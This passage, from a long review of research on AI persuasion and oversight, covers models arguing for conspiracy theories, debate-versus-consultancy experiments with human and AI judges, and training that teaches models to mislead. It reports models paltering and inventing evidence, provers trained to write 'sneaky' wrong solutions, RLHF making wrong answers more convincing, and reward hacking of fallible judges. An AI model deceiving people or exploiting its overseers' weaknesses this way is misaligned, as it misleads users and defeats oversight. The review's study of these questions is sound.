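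People who said they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called **need for cognition**, were harder to persuade. An increase of one standard deviation in the trait was associated with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the advisor's success rate. The trait's link with changes in confidence remained significant after a correction for testing ten traits, but its link with switching answers narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.054). Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no detectable protection, although it was associated with more accurate answers before the conversations.

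These students had no financial reason to be right, so the results may overstate how easily people change their minds when more is at stake. The researchers also measured their answers immediately after each conversation, so the results do not show whether the changes last.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested claims that people are more likely to have feelings about than the answer to a physics puzzle. (This is the conspiracy study cited earlier for its novelty ratings, now under a new title.) Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A language model then argued either for or against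 the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the argument against the theory was nearly always the honest control.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between the two shifts was well within chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which followed the instruction to mislead just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Neither experiment had a control group that talked about something else, but earlier work with the same method found almost no change in such groups.

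Costello and colleagues find the largest changes somewhat encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. As with the headline ratings, part of this difference may arise because the average starting belief was 55 out of 100, which left more room to fall than to rise.

Most of the factual claims in the misleading conversations were accurate. The ordinary GPT-4o made clearly false claims only 23% of the time when it promoted a theory. Even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by 11.5 points. The model could mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called **paltering**.

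In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so, and it often ended up arguing against it. When it did comply, its arguments had 64% of the effect that the ordinary model's had in the second experiment. Banning false statements therefore weakened the deception considerably, but the model could still palter, or mislead people with true statements. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they label its results exploratory.

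The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, and xAI's Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro lowered belief more than it raised it, by 25.3 points compared with 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

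The shifts in belief did not carry over equally to what people said they would post online. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by about 24 points. After Claude or Grok promoted a theory, that share rose by about 9 points, but the rise was not statistically significant for either model. People seem more cautious about repeating a claim than about believing it, although the posts were imaginary because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

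People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Unlike Danry and colleagues, the researchers asked about trust before the conversation, so the conversation could not have influenced participants' answers about trust.

Everyone who heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. It came immediately and with a notice that the AI might have used false information. It is unclear how well a later correction would work, or how long the belief would have lasted without one.

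### Does truth have an advantage?

The studies differ on whether deceptive or honest AI arguments affect people's accuracy more. In the quiz, deceptive arguments by Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while honest ones raised it by 12.2. These figures are not directly comparable, because people working alone were already right 70.2% of the time, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Honest arguments produced about 41% of the largest possible gain, while deceptive ones produced about 22% of the largest possible drop.

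| Test | Starting point | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude | 70% right alone | Corrects 41% of wrong answers | Overturns 22% of right answers |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek | 75% right alone | Corrects 34% of wrong answers | Overturns 23% of right answers |
| Jones and colleagues, first conversation | 90% confident | 82% switch | 60% switch |
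| Jones and colleagues, fifth conversation | 47% confident | 81% switch | 78% switch |
| Costello and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4o | Unsure | Belief moves 12.9 points | Belief moves 11.9 points |

The quiz percentages in the table are net changes calculated from the published averages, and the forecasts make Claude's less precise. The figures from Jones and colleagues combine experiments. They include only conversations in which the person disagreed with the AI and the AI's past record did not determine whether it was now telling the truth.

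Starting confidence explains much of the pattern. Jones and colleagues estimate that truth has an advantage of about 1 percentage point when people are 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points when they are 90% confident. People who are unsure seem to accept a good case for either side. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure and found no consistent advantage for truth, which fits this estimate. Starting confidence also matters in ordinary use because people often consult chatbots about things they do not know.

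Confidence alone cannot produce a truth advantage, since people can be just as confident when they are wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Yet at 90% confidence, the model's predicted success was 77% against wrong answers and 60% against right ones. Among students without feedback, unexplained hints changed 25% of answers when the hints were true and 32% when they were false. The advantage appeared only when the AI had to give reasons, which suggests that people were responding to something in the arguments, rather than that those with the right answer simply knew more and would have resisted any challenge. This analysis was exploratory, and an experiment designed to test this would be more convincing.

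What a judge can check also depends on the subject. When the models defended a wrong answer to one of the puzzles, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, and a careful listener had some chance of catching them. A case for a conspiracy theory may contain no false statements and mislead through what the advisor left out. But a puzzle's false answer can still be easier to defend than the true one, as Jones and colleagues found when the question was whether 0.999 recurring equals 1. It does, but many people intuitively think it does not.

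Some of the truth's advantage comes from models abandoning false positions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models abandoned their assigned position in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. With those conversations excluded, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), although the effect of starting confidence remained. Almost half of the abandoned positions involved one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. GPT-5, which the researchers used with a revised set of questions, never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. It still won more often with true answers in the final conversation (78% versus 63%), but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.06).

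The human advisors had a clearer truth advantage, winning 65% of final conversations with true answers and 33% with false ones. Their win rate was lowest, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected at the start. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they believe is false. If so, listeners are partly protected from false claims by other people's difficulty in lying, and they cannot count on an AI advisor having the same difficulty.

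## Debates in which one side argues for a falsehood

A person who hears a false argument from a single advisor has to find its weaknesses alone. In a debate, a second advisor who knows as much as the first and argues for the other answer helps to find them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that people could supervise very capable AI systems this way. Two equally capable systems would argue over an answer, and a person who knew less than either would pick the winner. The proposal rests on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. As Michael and colleagues summarise the reasoning, neither debater can get away with a claim that the other can convincingly refute, so training systems to win should teach them not to make such claims.

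Even when an argument can be refuted, the honest side has to find the refutation and the judge has to understand it. Some arguments are so tangled that neither debater can find the flaw.

If the premise holds, judges of a debate should choose the true answer more than half the time, and more often than judges who hear a single advisor of unknown honesty, a setup called consultancy. Judges should also become more accurate as debaters become more skilful, because a better honest debater exposes more lies. In consultancy, no opponent is there to expose them, so a more skilful liar deceives the judge more often. The error rate in debate shows how often the dishonest side persuaded the judge. Average accuracy in consultancy also includes cases with honest advisors, so it can hide how often dishonest advisors succeeded.

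The experiments differ from the original proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers and the judge always votes against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that one side was always wrong, and they let judges forgive false statements, since honest debaters also make mistakes. In at least one of their debates, the debater defending the correct answer lied, thinking it would help.

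### Stories the judge could not read

Two early studies with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022) and a two-turn sequel from the same year, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages. The judges could look at the passage for 90 seconds. According to Michael and colleagues, who describe both studies, judges may have learned as much by skimming as from the arguments. The debaters also faced at most one rebuttal, so lies received very little scrutiny.

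Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from judges, let them ask questions, and let them decide when to end each debate. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted as coming from the story. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software held back each speech until both were ready.

Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge in 40% of their sessions, whereas the dishonest side won only 16% of human debates. The published averages imply that judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest human consultant, so adding an opponent lowered their accuracy only slightly when the consultant was honest and raised it considerably when the consultant was dishonest. The judges were experienced, since they also debated and learned the correct answer after every session.

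GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was bad at arguing for false answers. With GPT-4 as a consultant, judges were more accurate when it lied (87%) than when it told the truth (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could recognize a dishonest consultant by its clumsy lies, but had no equally clear sign that a consultant was honest. Adding an opponent did not improve accuracy, which was 78% in GPT-4's debates and 80% in its consultancies.

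The researchers take the contrast between GPT-4 and the human debaters as evidence that skill helps debate and harms consultancy. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%. But neither change was statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the human debaters in many ways besides skill, such as repeating itself and quoting less than half as much of the story.

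Judges also made mistakes for different reasons in debates and consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Better arguers might leave out important evidence less often when defending the truth, but they would probably also make it harder for judges to get evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

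Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden stories but had GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, write both sides and submit the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. The debate result is close to the 89% that people who could read the whole story scored on a similar set of questions in earlier work. The researchers chose the 21 judges from 30 recruits for agreeing with each other and explaining their decisions well, without checking their answers against the key.

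### How hidden texts and verified quotations help the honest side

These results come from a setting that probably favours the honest debater. A judge who has never seen the story starts close to 50/50 and has no misconceptions for the dishonest debater to exploit. The story also settles the question, and both debaters can read it, so if the dishonest debater leaves out a passage, the honest one can quote it.

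The quotation tools make refutation even easier. Khan and colleagues' software checked each quotation against the story and marked those that matched, and judges were told to trust only the marked ones. A dishonest debater could still choose a misleading passage or misinterpret it, but could not invent one. Outside such an experiment, a liar can make up a statistic, and the judge must then decide whether to believe the honest side's denial.

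In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though debates quoted less of the story (an average of 3.5%, compared with 5.8%). The researchers suggest that debaters need less evidence because a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. This would not apply if the opponent knew too little to object.

Debate seems to help judges less when they can see everything the debaters can. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues, whose own experiment comes later in this section, that study found that debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

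### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose questions on which judges would already have opinions. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. One of the claims assessed was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. People on both sides can misjudge this claim, since someone who firmly believes in masks may reject a true statement about the limits of some of them. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite reference sources. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

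Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small average change hides two large ones, which appear when the published counts are added up separately for honest and dishonest consultants:

| Consultant argued for | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| The truth (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| The falsehood (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

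GPT-4o was about equally effective in both directions. Its lies left 63% of judges with the wrong answer, compared with 30% in the debates.

Debate's advantage in final accuracy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges (*p* < 0.01) and only 4.7 among sceptical ones (*p* = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but the difference between the two groups was not itself significant (*p* = 0.13). Any difference may come from how the judges responded to dishonest consultants, who left 71% of mainstream judges with the wrong answer but only 53% of sceptical ones. Honest consultants did almost as well with sceptical judges (82% right) as with mainstream ones (86%), so the sceptical judges were not just rejecting whatever the AI told them. However, each group had only 34 members, and most judged several claims, so a few unusually stubborn or trusting people could have had a large effect.

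Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge stated and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to a single advisor. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

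### Judges who start from a false belief

The most recent experiment used a much stronger model than the earlier ones did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides before 507 people, each of whom judged only one case, though the groups in the detailed results add up to 493. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One asked about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

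Before seeing any arguments, people chose between two general statements, such as that someone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one ever has. The researchers used these choices to select judges so that roughly half started from a false belief. The judges then answered the specific question, saw a debate or talked with a consultant, and answered again. The experiment had no hidden story and no tool for verifying quotations.

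| Judges' general belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate was significant after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). Most people who started with a false belief still chose the lie after hearing it refuted, but far fewer did than before.

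The debate group's initial accuracy happened to be well below 50%, so it may have improved only because people guessed again. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and the final 57.6% is not clearly better than that (*p* is about 0.18). The individual switches are better evidence that the debate helped. Of the 23 people who changed their answers, 19 (83%) moved towards the truth. Random switching would have produced about 59%, because 59% of people started out wrong.

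Two other groups saw the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant on its own. Across all three groups, which totaled 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, firmly above chance. This gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16 points in the paper's abstract. People still sided with the falsehood about 41% of the time, far more often than in the experiments with hidden stories.

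The design may have made lying harder than necessary. The researchers required each debater's arguments to fit the general statement on its side, so the dishonest debater in the supersonic case had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and the honest debater could cite Concorde in response. A dishonest debater who could admit that Concorde flew and misstate only the policy might have been more persuasive.

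The answer key also has weaknesses. The authors wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. One statement marked true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is doubtful because no one has printed a complete working heart or kidney for a patient. A well-informed person who rejected that statement could therefore have ended up among the judges classed as holding a false belief.

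After the debate, some people answered a different question on the same topic, which tested whether they had learned something general. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the debate carries over to other questions. However, 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other.

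### Debate compared with a single advisor

The table below shows how often judges chose the false answer. The rates for honest and dishonest consultants are taken or calculated from the published results. For human judges, Khan et al. and Carro et al. give only an average across all consultants, half of which lied.

| Study and arguer | Honest consultant | Dishonest consultant | Consultancy average | Debate |
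|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 12% | 40% | 26% | 16% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 26% | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 22% | 12% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 16% | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 51% | 42% |

Debate did better than the consultancy average in four of the five rows, by 9 or 10 points. The difference was significant in Rahman and colleagues' direct test (*p* < 0.01) and barely significant in Michael and colleagues' (*p* = 0.04). Michael and colleagues did not always assign sessions to the two formats at random. They devised the consultancies in June 2023, about four months after they started collecting debates, and the participants changed in the meantime. When they adjusted for differences between judges, *p* rose to 0.049.

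Carro and colleagues base their case on a significant gain in accuracy after debate and no gain after consultancy, which does not show that the two formats differ significantly. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, but with groups of 92 and 80 people, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Comparing judges with the same general belief widens the gap to about 11 points, which is still not significant (*p* about 0.14). The change in accuracy does differ between the groups (*p* about 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests), but the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve.

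The formats in that study also differed in length. Each speaker could write up to 100 words in each of three rounds, so debate judges read up to 600 words from Claude, while consultancy judges read up to 300. Michael et al. and Khan et al. avoided this problem by giving the consultant twice as much space as each debater. However, the consultancy judges could ask questions, while the debate judges read a finished transcript.

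Whether debate is worth using also depends on how often the single advisor lies. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time with an honest consultant, 37% with a dishonest one and 70% with a debate. If *h* is the share of honest advice, a consultancy gives an accuracy of

84*h* + 37(1 − *h*),

which equals 70 when *h* is about 0.70. By these figures, a single advisor that was right more than about 70% of the time would have served the judges better than a debate in which one side always lied. For the human arguers in the study by Michael and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 86%. This assumes that judges would treat a mostly honest advisor just as they treated these consultants, although they would probably learn to trust it more. It also ignores the purpose of the 2018 proposal, which was to supervise systems whose honesty nobody knows.

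### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would resist the lie better than one. After collecting the data, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had seen the same debate, and took the majority of their individual answers as the group's answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (*p* = 0.028). Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any human format in the study, but the gain from weighting after the debate amounts to only two of the 72 groups.

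A vote exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three judges vote independently and each is right 58.6% of the time, the average for all the human judges who answered the question debated, the majority will be right 62.8% of the time, very close to the observed 62.5%. But if each judge is right only 41.3% of the time, the majority is right just 37.1% of the time. Voting therefore helps only once the debate has brought the average judge above 50%. In groups where most members held the false general belief, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and still only 41.7% of the time after it.

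Discussion made people more confident but did not clearly improve their accuracy. In one experiment, people who had seen a debate discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, in an online chat with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. In another experiment, each person read arguments from two AI models, one on each side, and could reply to them. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1.

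The consultancies had the same effect, raising confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 while accuracy fell slightly. A supervisor who relied on judges' confidence would therefore wrongly conclude that the consultancies had worked. Confidence was more informative after debates. Among judgments with confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgments in the same sample. But only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a supervisor would need another way to handle the rest.

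### When the judge is an AI model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so training a model by debate would probably require an AI to do most of the judging. In some early comparisons, people judged more accurately than AI. In the study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies, compared with 88% and 78% for people.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates about as well as people did (69.8% versus 70.1%), and better when the researchers told it to adopt the background and beliefs of one of the participants (78.5%). Rahman and colleagues suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. However, GPT-4o may have recognised some of the claims from its training data, whereas Khan and colleagues' AI judges did no better than chance when they were not shown the arguments.

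Carro and colleagues asked their AI judges for an answer before showing them anything, which makes prior knowledge visible. Most of the models already knew most of the answers:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
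| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgments, with weaker AI models, which do not, but seven of these eight models were still more accurate after the debate than the human judges. They had less to gain because debate can add little for a judge who already knows the answer. It can still make that judge less accurate, since half of what the judge reads argues for the wrong answer.

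The small models at the bottom of the table had a more basic weakness, a tendency to favor whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. A dishonest debater could gain more with such a judge by speaking first than by making a better argument. The researchers presented every debate in both orders, which reveals this bias but does not make the judge more accurate.

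To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancies. When it was given a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly after debates and fell from 92% to 75% after consultancies. Claude seems to have deferred to a single advisor, whichever side the advisor took, but used debates to find support for the belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction. When it started from a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates. The researchers told the models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its assigned belief may have been following the first instruction.

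Panels of AI judges did not show the improvement that came from combining human verdicts. The accuracy of majority votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% after the debate, which was not a significant change, and seven copies did no better than three. Copies of one model with the same assigned belief tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors lack the independence that makes voting useful. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

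Discussion helped only in mixed panels. When seven judges came from a pool of different models and had different personal backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered.

Wrong answers may also be more persuasive than right ones when identical judges talk to each other. In panels of three copies of the same judge, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one only 17.7% of the time. This would contradict the 2018 premise, but the difference was far from significant after correction (*p* = 0.55). There was much clearer evidence that judges gave in to the majority. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

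## Misleading arguments learned in training

In the tests described so far, the experimenter usually told a person or an AI model which false answer to defend. A model can also learn to write misleading arguments without being told to, if its developers reward it for convincing a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. Researchers study this by training a model with such rewards and then checking its answers against an answer key.

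### Why a reward for convincing can favour falsehood

Training of this kind repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, each with an argument.
2. A judge reads each answer and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score.
3. The verdict becomes the reward, a number attached to that answer.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that answers like the highly rewarded ones become more likely.

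Because the training loop doesn't check answers against an answer key, a false answer that convinces the judge earns as much reward as a true one. Judges make some mistakes repeatedly, such as trusting long or confident answers. If a model happens to exploit one of these weaknesses, training rewards it for doing so again. Exploiting such mistakes to earn more reward, instead of doing the task better, is usually called **reward hacking**.

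A simple formula shows how the two compete. If the model is right in a share *c* of its answers, and the judge accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, the average reward is

*c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

Suppose that *c* is 60%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 40%, which gives an average reward of 0.70. Getting another 10% of the questions right would add 0.05. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 65% of them instead of 40%, would add 0.10. After that, getting another 10% of the questions right would add only 0.025, because the judge now accepts right and wrong answers at more similar rates. If *f* ever reaches *t*, right answers get no more reward than wrong ones. Whether training makes the model more accurate or its wrong answers more convincing depends on whether the model finds it easier to learn the subject or the judge's weaknesses.

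### Selecting the most persuasive draft

Developers can also optimise a model's arguments without changing its weights, for example by generating several drafts and picking the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues varied the number of drafts to create arguers of different strengths and test how this affected the accuracy of AI judges. The model that chose the drafts, like the judge, could not read the hidden story.

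The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models, by varying the amount of selection or revising drafts after criticism, and entered them in a tournament. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. The researchers then had copies of the same debater argue against each other about new questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged these debates more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive.

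For consultants, selection instead lowered the judge's accuracy. It improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve at the latter. Some decline is also unavoidable if consultants become persuasive enough, since a judge who always follows the consultant is right only half the time. Two stronger debaters don't push accuracy towards 50% in this way, because the judge has to reject one of them.

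These curves come from AI judges only, so people may respond differently to stronger selection. Selection is also fairly mild pressure, because it can only pick from what the model already writes. Training changes what the model writes, so arguments the model would almost never have produced before can become common.

### Trained arguments in front of human judges

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to deceive a checker. This model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems in one of two roles. The researchers rewarded it for correct, convincing solutions in the "helpful" role and for wrong, convincing solutions in the "sneaky" role. A smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was right. In each round, the researchers used the answer key to train the verifier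 on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against the improved verifier.

The sneaky solutions are planted deceptions because the researchers asked for wrong answers, but the prover learned on its own how to make them convincing. Over the rounds of training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. When GPT-4 graded the solutions step by step, it marked more and more of the sneaky prover's steps correct, so the errors were becoming subtler.

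The prover had trained against a small AI model, but what it learned also worked on people. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by this, and they stress the benefit that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The verifier became harder to fool as training went on, but it had the advantage of learning from earlier deceptions with the correct answers provided.

The researchers wanted solutions that met two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. They proved that their game has a stable outcome, in which neither player gains by changing strategy, exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes that provers can compute any function, which is not guaranteed for real models.

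Because it was also trained for checkability, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model rewarded only for correct answers, although people found that model's solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a **legibility tax**. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a follow-up from 2026, proposes avoiding it by training one model to find the answer and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check.

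#### Ordinary training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people even when nobody wants them to. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards that imitated human approval. People then judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers could see the passage but had only three minutes. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

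The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. The first imitated human verdicts from the experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which people judged answers and arguments about the same kind of passage. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Mistaken verdicts on all outputs, before and after |
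|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, people were wrong more than half the time. Their approval of the outputs rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, while correctness barely changed.

These figures also show that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, people would have accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs per 100 after training, while the number of right ones they accepted would have changed by about −5, +1 and 0. So people had not simply become more lenient towards everything the trained models wrote.

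Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily misled people could explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the people who judged the reading answers and for 90% of the programmers. The judges didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

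Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly, sometimes arguing for one option and concluding with the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more believable. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that people wrote. One of them passed every test a person tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for that problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to spot.

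When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than training in general, made the answers more misleading.

The evidence that "ordinary" training teaches models to mislead is stronger for reading than for programming. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to base a reward on them, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Passing these tests correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63), but a model trained on two easy tests will predictably neglect the harder ones. The models were also small, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words. People with more time, or with an opposing argument to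 read, might have caught more of the errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried an existing method meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs written by a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs written by a model after ordinary training, so a method that detects deliberately trained deception may not detect deception that arises in ordinary training.

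#### Persuasion training and factual accuracy

The largest study with people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 language models persuaded 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. It also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods had larger effects than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. Where they increased persuasiveness, they also systematically lowered factual accuracy.

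Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain in persuasiveness to models' ability to find and use information quickly. This leaves open whether the false claims helped persuade people. A model that learns to supply more facts may simply get more of them wrong, and its accurate claims may account for most of the persuasion. Political positions also can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so the study can't show whether people's judgments got worse, only that more persuasive models gave them less accurate information.

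### Training against an AI judge

The more recent training experiments used AI judges, not people, to test whether an opponent can stop a model from exploiting the judge. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to report an improvement, after training models to win debates against copies of themselves. They assigned each debater an answer to a question about a story the judge could not see.

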